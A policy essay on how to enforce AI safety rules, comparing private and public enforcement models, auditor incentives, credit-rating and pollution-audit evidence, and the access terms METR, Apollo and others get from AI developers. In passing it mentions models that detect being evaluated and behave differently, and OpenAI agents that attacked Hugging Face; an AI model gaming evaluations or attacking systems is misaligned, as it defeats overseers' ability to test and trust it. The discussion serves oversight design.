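Landes and Posner compared private firms with an ideal public agency, so they did not conclude that real agencies do better. They expected private enforcement to work well where victims can easily tell that a violation occurred and who committed it. Breach of contract fits this description better than burglary, because burglary victims rarely know who the burglar was. AI rules cover both kinds of violation. A company will often notice that an AI system has broken into its network, and it can sue if it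 learns whose system it was. But if a developer skips a test, nobody outside the developer is likely to notice.

### Why large harms reverse the result

Polinsky (1979) showed in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* that private enforcers would do too little if the harm were large enough. A private firm has to collect at least as much in fines as it spends on catching violators. When a violation does enormous harm, society wants to deter nearly everyone, which leaves few people to fine. The government can't make up for this by raising the fine without limit, because a violator can't pay more than it has. A public agency can run at a loss, so it can keep enforcing when a private firm would go out of business.

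In Polinsky's model, people gain different amounts from breaking a rule, and each person breaks it if the gain exceeds the expected fine. Welfare is the violators' gains minus the harm they do to others and the cost of enforcement. The violators' gains count because some violations are worthwhile, such as double-parking outside a hospital in an emergency. A public enforcer chooses the detection probability that maximizes welfare, while a private monopolist chooses the one that maximizes its profit. If private firms compete, they enter the business until profits fall to zero.

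Suppose, using invented numbers, that gains from violations are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the largest fine anyone can pay is 100, and catching a share p of violators costs 20p². The expected fine is 100p, so everyone who would gain less than that complies, and the remaining share of the population, 1 − p, violates. The enforcers collect 100p(1 − p) in fines.

- **Competing firms** enter until fines just cover costs, so 100p(1 − p) = 20p², which gives p = 0.83.
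- **A monopolist** maximizes 100p(1 − p) − 20p², which gives p = 0.42.
- **A public enforcer** maximizes 50(1 − p²) − h(1 − p) − 20p², where h is the harm from each violation and 50(1 − p²) is the violators' total gain. This gives p = h/140, up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the resulting welfare at three levels of harm, with the fine kept at 100.

| Harm per violation | No enforcement | Monopolist | Competing firms | Public enforcer |
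|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 8.7 | −6.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | −50 | −20.5 | −15.3 | −14.3 |
| 1,000 | −950 | −545.5 | −165.3 | −20 |

At a harm of 50, Landes and Posner are right that competing firms enforce too much. The best detection rate is 36 percent, but competing firms catch 83 percent, and society would be better off with no enforcement than with theirs. The monopolist comes close to the best rate. But the monopolist enforces too little once the harm exceeds about 58, and competing firms enforce too little once it exceeds about 117.

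At a harm of 1,000, the public enforcer spends 20, deters everyone and collects nothing. Competing firms can't afford to do this, so one person in six still breaks the rule, causing about 167 in harm. Public enforcement would still be better if it cost five times as much, since welfare would then be −100. Competing firms would do better only if public enforcement cost more than eight times as much.

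Polinsky proves that if the harm is large enough, private enforcers do less than a public enforcer would, and public enforcement is better for society however much more it costs. This holds whenever nobody's gain from a violation exceeds what they can pay, so that a fine can deter everyone. If some people can't be deterred, they go on paying fines, which might keep private enforcers in business. The result then needs one of three further conditions: undeterrable violators are few, violators have little wealth to pay fines with, or the cost of detection rises without limit as detection approaches certainty.

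Some AI developers may be impossible to deter, if they value a lead over their rivals more than everything they own. But the condition on costs is plausible for AI. No known test finds every dangerous capability, so detecting violations with certainty may be impossible at any price.

According to Polinsky, Landes and Posner later accepted that their result also requires violators to be rich enough that their wealth does not limit the fine. This is least likely to be true for the largest harms, and preventing catastrophes is the main reason for wanting AI safety rules.

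### Paying more for each catch

If fines are too small to support enough enforcement, the government could add its own money by paying a bounty for each violator caught. Polinsky shows that a large enough bounty can bring competing firms as close as the government wants to the best level of enforcement, but each catch can be expensive. In the example, competing firms would catch 95 percent of violators for a bounty of 380 and 99 percent for a bounty of 1,980, which is almost twenty times the fine.

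In the example, a monopolist would never catch more than half of violators, however large the bounty. Raising the detection rate increases the number of catches until the rate reaches half, after which violators become scarce so quickly that the number falls. The prospect of fewer total catches doesn't hold competing firms back, because each bears only a small part of the loss.

Enforcers of AI rules would probably be closer to monopolists. To find a skipped test, they need access to internal records and unreleased models, and neither a developer nor a legislature is likely to give that access to every firm that asks. A team of assessors inside a developer therefore has few rivals in finding violations there. Cheaper monitoring would not make a monopolist catch enough violators. If catching violators cost 1p² instead of 20p², competing firms in the example would catch 99 percent of them even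 without a bounty, while a monopolist would still catch just under half.

Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, explain why no payment based on the number of catches can fix this. Suppose 100 companies could gain by breaking a rule. If a lax monitor catches 20 percent of violators, 80 companies might break it, and the monitor would catch 16. If a strict monitor catches 80 percent, only 20 companies might break it, and the monitor would again catch 16. A government that sees only the 16 catches has to pay both monitors the same, so a monitor chooses the lax approach because it is cheaper.

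A higher fine does not necessarily help either. When gains are spread evenly, as in these examples, doubling the fine halves the highest detection rate that any payment for catches can achieve. The expected fine therefore stays the same, and half of the companies still break the rule.

Buechel and Muehlheusser also consider monitors who want to prevent violations whether or not they are rewarded for it. This probably describes many AI evaluators, who often chose the work because they worry about the technology. A strongly motivated monitor may check strictly without a bounty, and adding a bounty can make it check less, because laxer checking leaves more violators to catch. In one numerical version of the model, such a monitor catches 75 percent of violators without a bounty but only 62.5 percent with one.

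A safety researcher is very unlikely to let violations happen deliberately in order to catch more of them. But an evaluator whose donors judge it by how many headline findings it produces might move staff away from companies that have become careful, even though those companies are careful partly because they know someone is watching.

### A model of AI auditors

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies similar reasoning to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. In its model, AI companies race to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety precautions moves faster but risks a disaster. Each company has a private monitor, which is either diligent or careless. Diligence costs more, and the government cannot directly observe which monitors are diligent.

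A company, however, deals with its monitor every week and soon learns whether the monitor has good tools and capable staff. In the cases that matter most, companies take precautions only if their monitor is diligent.

The government can pay monitors in two ways. It can pay a bounty whenever a monitor catches an unsafe company. It can also pay every monitor in advance and take the money back if a company turns out to have been unsafe and its monitor missed it. Bova and colleagues call these withdrawable payments "vigilant incentives". The result depends on four quantities:

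- **r_h** is a diligent monitor's profit before any government payment, set at −1.
- **r_l** is a careless monitor's profit before any government payment, set at 0.
- **p_l** is the probability that a careless monitor catches an unsafe company, also set at 0.
- **g** is the government's payment for each company monitored, set at 1.2.

A monitor can work out what it will earn from each choice:

| Monitor | What companies do | Earnings with a bounty | Earnings with a withdrawable payment |
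|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | Take precautions | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 |
| Careless | Skip precautions | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

With a bounty, the diligent monitor pays for good tools and then finds no violations. Raising the bounty to 1,000 would not help, because the monitor would never collect it. If careless monitors sometimes catch a company by luck, a higher bounty makes carelessness more profitable.

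With a withdrawable payment, the diligent monitor keeps the money because its companies behave, and the careless monitor loses it. Diligence pays better whenever

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²).

With the values above, the right-hand side is (0 + 1) / (1 − 0) = 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough. Here the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being diligent. If careless monitors caught half of unsafe companies, they would sometimes keep the payment by luck, so it would have to exceed 1.33. The probability is squared, apparently because two companies race each other and a monitor keeps its payment only if it catches both.

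Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 monitors and 50 companies that gradually copied their highest-earning peers. With bounties, the monitors became careless and the companies unsafe. Withdrawable payments made many monitors diligent, but not all. After a long safe period, some companies took precautions out of habit, and some monitors stopped investing because nothing seemed to go wrong. Unsafe companies then reappeared.

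In further tests reported in the journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), the scheme still worked when bounties made up 10 percent of the payments but collapsed at 20 percent. It also worked less well with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a bad sign for frontier AI, where there are only about six. Bova warns that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if auditors win future work by exposing unsafe companies.

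These results come from a simple model, and nobody has tried such payments on AI auditors. But the table does not depend on the simulation. If companies can judge their monitor and behave accordingly, we should expect bounties to fail.

### Someone has to find the misses

Polinsky's private firms and Bova's bounty hunters both fail because they earn money from violations, which good enforcement prevents. Withdrawable payments avoid this problem by also paying monitors in years when no violations are found, but someone then has to find out whether companies behaved well or the monitor missed something. The monitor can't be trusted to report its own misses, so Bova and colleagues say their scheme needs a government that can check AI companies independently.

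Their formula assumes the government finds every miss. If it finds only a share d, a careless monitor often keeps its payment, so the payment has to exceed 1/d with the values above. The government has to pay more than 2 if it finds half of all misses, and more than 10 if it finds a tenth. If a diligent audit costs $5 million a year more than a careless one and the government would discover a quarter of misses, each monitor must have more than $20 million a year at stake.

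A public body therefore needs to retest only a sample of the models that the monitors passed, and a larger payment can make up for a smaller sample. But it needs the access and expertise to catch what a specialist missed, and supporters of private verifiers doubt that governments have them.

The European Commission comes closest to this ability. It could in principle test models that a private auditor had already passed, although the AI Act gives it no auditors to pay or penalize in this way. California can remove a verifier that misleads the state, but only after discovering that it was misled. California and Illinois have given more thought to who may audit than to how to detect a bad audit.

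The government could also penalize auditors for their mistakes. Bova finds that a large enough penalty for missing a danger drives out careless auditors, except where the risk is very low. But the penalty has to spare auditors who did everything they reasonably could, because nobody would take the job if even diligent auditors faced a serious chance of ruin.

### How well the models fit AI

Few companies develop frontier AI, and fines differ enormously from place to place. Suppose a private firm employs 20 specialists at a cost of $5 million a year, and six developers together commit one violation a year. If the firm catches 60 percent of violations and keeps the fines, California's maximum fine of $1 million would bring in an average of $600,000 a year, so the firm would close. A single fine of $600 million, which is possible in Europe for a large company, would cover the same firm's costs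 for 120 years. Many rivals would then start looking for violations too, much as Landes and Posner feared. If they stopped all violations, they would all lose their income, and with only six developers this could happen within a year or two.

In most current proposals, auditors earn fees from developers instead of collecting fines. They are paid whether or not they find anything, so they can stay in business even if deterrence succeeds. This removes the break-even problem in Polinsky's model. But a fixed fee does not reward diligence, because a careless auditor earns the same fee and spends less. If the developer also chooses the auditor, it may prefer a careless one, though field evidence is needed to show how much this affects auditors' behavior.

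A developer that can choose how much auditing to buy will also buy too little. Suppose a thorough audit costs $10 million and would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, of which $4 million would fall on the developer. The audit would prevent five times as much harm as it costs, but the developer would save less than half of what it paid. Illinois's yearly requirement makes the developer pay for an audit, but it doesn't ensure that the audit is thorough.

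Insurers have better incentives than monitors paid by fees or bounties. An insurer collects its premium in years when nothing goes wrong and loses money when it misses a danger that then causes harm, so insurance works much like a payment that can be withdrawn. Victims and courts, rather than a government laboratory, find the dangers the insurer missed.

The advantage holds only for harm that someone notices, traces to the developer and proves in court, and it shrinks for losses far above the policy's limit. An insurer also loses nothing when a developer skips a required test and no harm results, so the public may not learn of the danger until harm occurs.

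Undetected harms are a problem for every enforcer. A criminal might use a model to write malicious software, and the victim might never learn that AI was involved. A public agency has no special ability to find such cases, but it can look for the cause instead of the harm by demanding test records and examining the model, and its budget doesn't depend on what it finds.

Bova and his co-authors prefer private monitors to a government regulator. In their simulations, a public regulator with the same detection rate eliminated unsafe behavior wherever it harmed society, which private monitors did not do. But the regulator also slowed companies down where risks were low and society would have gained from faster progress. Private monitors did less damage in those cases because they stopped investing when they could not change what companies did.

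This comparison seems unfair to the public regulator. Bova and colleagues assume that it enforces every rule at full strength regardless of the risk, whereas Landes and Posner considered the freedom to hold back one of a public agency's main advantages. A real agency would probably fall somewhere between these two descriptions. Bova and colleagues also find that excessive regulation matters little once the harm to outsiders is large enough. Their case for private monitors is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that frontier AI rules are meant to prevent.

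### Bribes and staged violations

Becker and Stigler wanted enforcers to keep the whole fine so that nobody could profitably bribe them. Landes and Posner considered taxing enforcers to keep them from enforcing too much, but a tax that reduces their share makes bribery profitable again. If an enforcer received only $5 million of a $50 million fine, any bribe between those amounts would leave both the enforcer and the violator better off.

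If the reward is larger than the fine, an enforcer can profit by arranging violations. In the earlier example, the bounty was 1,980 and the fine was only 100. An enforcer could pay someone 500 to break the rule, cover the fine, and still make 1,380. An AI developer is unlikely to break the law to help its auditor earn a bounty, but the auditor could exaggerate an ambiguous test result to earn one.

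Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, found both problems in English history. Informers usually received half of the fine, and many took bribes to drop cases. Under a 1744 law, anyone who turned in a beggar earned ten shillings, while the beggar faced only a few days in a house of correction. Enforcers and beggars therefore arranged offenses and split the reward.

Competition among enforcers can prevent bribery, but only if several of them know about the same offense. Notorious offenders in England sometimes refused to pay off an informer because they expected another one to prosecute them anyway. Bribery was worse when the king gave one person the sole right to prosecute an offense. One such monopolist, Sir Stephen Proctor, provoked so many complaints that James I imprisoned him in the Tower of London.

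Bova argues that powerful companies would find it hard to collude with most of a large group of auditors. But Garoupa and Klerman's work suggests that having many auditors is not enough. If ten auditors are licensed but only one has seen a developer's internal records, the developer needs to win over only that one. Instead of cash, it could offer a larger contract next year or better access to its models. Sending the same evidence to a second auditor or a public agency would make such favors much less useful.

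In thirteenth-century England, victims could prosecute many crimes themselves. Garoupa and Klerman report that about 40 percent of these cases ended in a private settlement, in effect a bribe to drop the charge. Judges then began sending abandoned cases to a jury anyway. Settlements became less common because paying off the victim no longer protected the offender. Private prosecutions also fell by more than half, because the settlement had been the victim's only reward. A reform that stops AI auditors from profiting from their silence may also have to give them another reason to do the work.

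### Rewards for whistleblowers

A whistleblower reward is also a bounty, but it avoids the main problem with bounties. A monitoring firm has to pay for staff and tools before it knows whether there are any violations to find. An engineer at an AI company learns about a skipped test in the course of ordinary work, at almost no extra cost. If the company obeys the rules and nobody claims a reward, the engineer still earns a salary and is still there to notice any later violation.

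A reward could therefore substantially raise the chance of detection at little public cost, especially for violations that leave no trace outside the company. It would also make bribery harder, because if ten employees know about a skipped test, the company has to pay all ten to stay quiet, and each can ask for more money later.

The size of the reward matters. When Landes and Posner wrote in 1974, the American tax authorities paid informers up to 10 percent of the extra tax that their tips brought in. Landes and Posner interpreted this low ceiling as a way to keep informing from becoming an industry. A 10 percent reward would be $100,000 for California's maximum fine, which is little compared with a career at a leading AI company. For a $600 million fine it would be $60 million, enough to tempt some people to invent a violation.

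A large reward could also encourage an employee to delay reporting. Landes and Posner point out that an enforcer who learns of a planned crime may earn more by letting it happen, because the completed crime carries a heavier penalty. Similarly, an engineer who could stop an unsafe test with an email today might earn more by reporting a serious violation next month. Paying as much for an early warning as for a completed violation would reduce this temptation, but officials would then have to judge which warnings were genuine.

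The people responsible for a violation might also claim the reward themselves, perhaps through a friend. If the reward were the whole fine, this would cancel the punishment. A reward of 10 percent of the fine would cancel only a tenth of the punishment, which is a good reason to keep rewards well below the fine.

Employees can't report everything that matters. They may know that their company skipped a test, but not what the test would have found. Someone with legal authority also has to follow up on a tip, demand the records and impose the fine that pays for the reward. In California and New York, that would mostly fall to each state's attorney general, whose office would need staff who can judge whether a tip reveals a dangerous omission or only an employee's grudge.

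## Whether monitors stay honest when the monitored company pays

An enforcer that does plenty of checking may still lie about what it finds. Auditors, certifiers and raters usually earn their fees from the companies they judge, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The best measurement of this leniency comes from a randomized experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

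Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose its auditor, agreed on a fee and paid it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the factories to a new system for two years and left the others under the original one.

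Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random instead of letting factories choose them. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper testing. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the audited factories to repeat the measurements (the study calls these visits "backchecks"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

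The engineers measured pollution in both groups, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the truth. According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a pollution reading as legal. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

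Gujarat's old auditors reported at most about one violator in eight. In the earlier example, a fine of about $52 million was enough to deter a developer that gained $30 million by skipping its tests and had a 58 percent chance of being punished. If the people judging the evidence were as unreliable as Gujarat's old auditors, the fine would have to be about $350 million.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because every treated factory got the whole package. Random assignment of auditors might account for nearly all of the improvement, or it might have had little effect without the backchecks. But some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not from recruiting more honest people.

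The regulator also deserves some of the credit. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board approved the changes and had members on the study team. It could also close factories that polluted too much, which gave owners a reason to care what the auditors wrote. Most AI evaluators have no such authority behind them. The danger of an AI model is also harder to measure than a factory's emissions, which an engineer can test with a probe and compare with a legal limit. Two honest experts can test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

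### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default. Until the 1970s, investors paid for these grades. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For several years, then, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while investors were paying it, and rose to about the same level as Moody's after it began charging issuers. They rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest, among bonds that promised S&P larger fees or had weaker credit. Moody's was already charging issuers, so a general change in the bond market is unlikely to explain the result. However, the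 study does not prove that the higher ratings were wrong, since S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low.

Other research suggests that being paid by issuers also makes raters slower to downgrade. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, and found that Rapid Ratings was quicker to downgrade companies heading for default.

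The worst failures involved collateralized debt obligations, securities that bundle many loans and sell the safest slices with the top grade, AAA. Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 of them in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* One leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its own model justified. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the deals it rated AAA met only its standard for the next grade down. The deals with the most generous adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

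In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Competition could have the same effect on licensed verifiers if AI developers choose among them. Hadfield and Clark want government to remove lax verifiers, but these would be harder to identify than lax rating agencies, because investors could check ratings against defaults and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

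Ordinary corporate bonds are a more encouraging case. Covitz and Harrison (2003), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, looked at about 2,000 rating changes and the bond prices that preceded them. Agencies that were protecting their clients would have delayed downgrades until well after the market noticed the trouble. Covitz and Harrison found little sign of this and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputations.

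Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so a rating agency loses little by offending any one of them, and enough bonds default to expose a careless rater. A few banks brought most of the complex mortgage deals, and there was little history by which to judge those deals. Frontier AI has about six developers and an even shorter history, so it looks more like the mortgage deals.

### Company audits before and after Enron

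Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, of which $27 million was for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the next year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, moved the job of hiring them from managers to a committee of the board, and made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years.

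The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), and that these firms had worse inspection records than those that stayed. The auditors who replaced them were more likely to issue the opinion clients least want to pay for, a warning that the company might not survive.

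Foreign companies listed in the United States provide a cleaner comparison, because some governments refused to let American inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and to warn that a client might not survive, than auditors it could not inspect. The prospect of inspection therefore seems to make auditors tougher even when the client pays them.

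The board's oversight has not made financial auditors reliable. Its inspectors found significant deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. They deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But financial auditing has detailed standards, licensing exams and more than a century of practice. AI auditing has none of these yet, so an inspector would have little to measure an AI auditor's work against.

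### Breast implants

A company usually needs a certificate from a "notified body" before it can sell a medical device in the European Union. Notified bodies are mostly private firms. Governments authorize them, and manufacturers choose and pay them. This arrangement resembles a regulatory market more closely than anything in American finance does.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, approved the quality controls of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, and PIP employees hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time several hundred thousand women around the world had the implants.

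TÜV was itself a victim of the deception, and there is no evidence that it knew. The case therefore shows how little a paid certifier may do when nobody requires more, though it is a poor example of bribery. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. EU law now requires a surprise visit at least once every five years. Public inspectors had a mixed record too. The US Food and Drug Administration visited PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a list of faults, while the French authorities took another decade to discover the silicone.

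A broader comparison gives qualified support to public approval. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes for Medical Devices* (Hwang et al., 2016) followed 309 new devices. Of those approved first in Europe, 27 percent later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14 percent of those approved first in the United States. But European rules also required less clinical evidence at the time, so some of the difference must come from the rules rather than from who applied them.

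An AI developer that knows when the testers are coming could show them a more cautious model than the one it uses, much as PIP hid its silicone from inspectors. Surprise visits would help, but less than they do in a factory if the model itself can detect a test and behave differently. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior.

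### Factory inspections for Western brands

Clothing and electronics brands use private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, and sometimes make the supplier pay for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when someone on the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

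The study is large, but it did not randomly assign which suppliers paid for their audits. A factory that volunteers to pay may have better conditions, and so fewer violations to report. The results about experience and training show that some of what looks like dishonesty is lack of skill. Changing who pays will not make monitors better at recognizing a locked fire exit or a model that hides its abilities.

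Having the brand pay does not make the auditor loyal to the workers either, because a brand wants to avoid a scandal but also wants cheap shirts on time. In August 2012, the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi received a respected certificate for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people.

### Where private monitoring held up

Inspections improved in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. More than 200 brands signed the Accord, a binding agreement with unions. Brands paid into a common fund according to how much they bought, and an independent chief inspector decided which factories to visit. The inspectors covered more than 1,600 factories and published their reports. Brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused repairs, and unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its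 promises. One brand paid $2.3 million to settle such a case.

The Accord was entirely private, so it counts against the view that only governments can enforce safety rules. But it followed a disaster that embarrassed the whole industry, and the unions that helped run it represented the people at risk. Current AI schemes give likely victims no such role. The brands could also punish a factory in a simple way because they were its customers.

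Kosher certification is more surprising, because food companies choose and pay the certifiers directly. In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Timothy Lytton argues that American certifiers became reliable anyway after a long history of fraud. Observant customers watch for mistakes and publicize them. Certifiers also rely on one another's approval of ingredients, so each has a reason to expose a careless competitor. Many inspectors share the customers' faith.

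Many AI evaluators have a similar personal motive, though they mostly lack the other advantages. An ice cream certifier loses customers if people learn that it is careless, but the people an unsafe model would hurt may not even know the evaluator exists, and may have no business to withdraw from it.

Research on financial auditors provides some evidence that reputation and lawsuits can outweigh a fee. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that among American companies in financial trouble, auditors who earned large consulting fees from a company were no less likely to warn that it might fail. But a bankruptcy is public and can lead investors to sue an auditor who gave no warning. If an AI evaluator misses a dangerous ability that nobody ever exploits, no event reveals the mistake.

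### What AI developers control

The best-known AI evaluators have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees. METR relies on donations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for assessing models, although developers give it access and free use of their systems. But a developer can reward or punish an evaluator without paying it.

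In August 2026 OpenAI and outside researchers published separate accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked for the outside inquiry, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The inquiry covered events from 26 June to 13 July. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text.

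Dependence on OpenAI for access is probably a bigger problem than the $400,000 of computing credits the company supplied for this work, because an evaluator that annoys OpenAI can find another donor but has no other way to read its internal records. The credits were worth less than 1 percent of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had recently raised. METR lists its assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, as partnerships with the companies. The assessments it lists as having no company involvement are of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

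A commenter on the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* at the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American crash investigators get. The criticism seems fair. Six days of work by capable people is worth having, but the company under investigation should not decide how long an investigation lasts.

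The most friction has been over what evaluators may publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. By mid-October both companies were seeking significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed inside one company from working at another at the same time.

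Protecting secrets this way could worsen the conflict of interest, because an evaluator allowed to work for only one developer depends entirely on that client. It also cannot compare developers, which is one of the best ways to notice that a company's safeguards are unusually weak. METR made such a comparison for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all taking part.

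Anthropic's eventual terms for METR were better than these negotiations suggested. Сизов (2026) quotes them in the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customers' data, privileged legal advice and the design of its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

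These categories are narrower than the terms of the assessment METR published in November, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR lost most of its best evidence to the removals. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some removals were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. The October categories may prevent this from happening again, or "the design of its models" may be broad enough to cover much of the same material.

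Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is flattering to Anthropic, because a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

OpenAI's terms in November were more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, but no document recorded it and OpenAI would not confirm it, readers would learn only that Apollo had heard something it could not publish.

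| Assessment | Who chose the assessor | Money and computing | What the developer can remove or delay | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | No fee; about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI | Non-public information | A report that notes any important removals |
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Anthropic | No fee; Anthropic supplies offices, laptops and tools | Information in categories defined in advance | Its assessments, and its opinion of any removal |
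| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies computing | Confidential information, including evidence; it can also ask for a delay | Two reports, with limits on what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Intellectual property and other non-public information; it can also ask for a delay | A report on released models only |

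The developer chose the assessor every time. The four assessors at OpenAI also have different jobs. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz sees Goodfire's role as much like contract work. That work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public should not count it as oversight.

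Payment is a bigger concern with Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged that funding from an industry pool or the government would be better. The two companies had announced in December 2025 that they would jointly sell Claude to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. American rules generally forbid an accounting firm from auditing a company with which it has that kind of business relationship. Accenture does not seem to meet Anthropic's own standard of financial independence.

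There is no good evidence that any of these evaluators has softened a finding. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic disputes, and Transluce announced the limits of its access before it began work. But the researchers in Gujarat could prove that auditors were lying only because they took their own pollution measurements, and nobody has checked AI evaluators' findings in the same way.

### Assigning the auditor and pooling the fees

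The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $3 million a year from a developer and expects the work to last five more years. If a critical report would raise its chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, the report costs it $7.5 million in expected profit. If backchecks catch one false report in five, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $37.5 million to deter the auditor from filing one. If a public agency assigns the auditor and the developer cannot replace it, a critical report costs the auditor nothing, and a small penalty is enough.

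Politics has been the main obstacle to this remedy. In 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to assign credit raters to complex securities. Congress reduced it to a study with instructions to act on the results, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board. AI also has a shortage of candidates. If only four or five organizations can test a frontier model, and some of them have done joint research with the developer or sell it services, the agency may have just two or three to draw from at random. It would need to let developers object to a monitor on security grounds, but the agency should decide whether the objection is sound.

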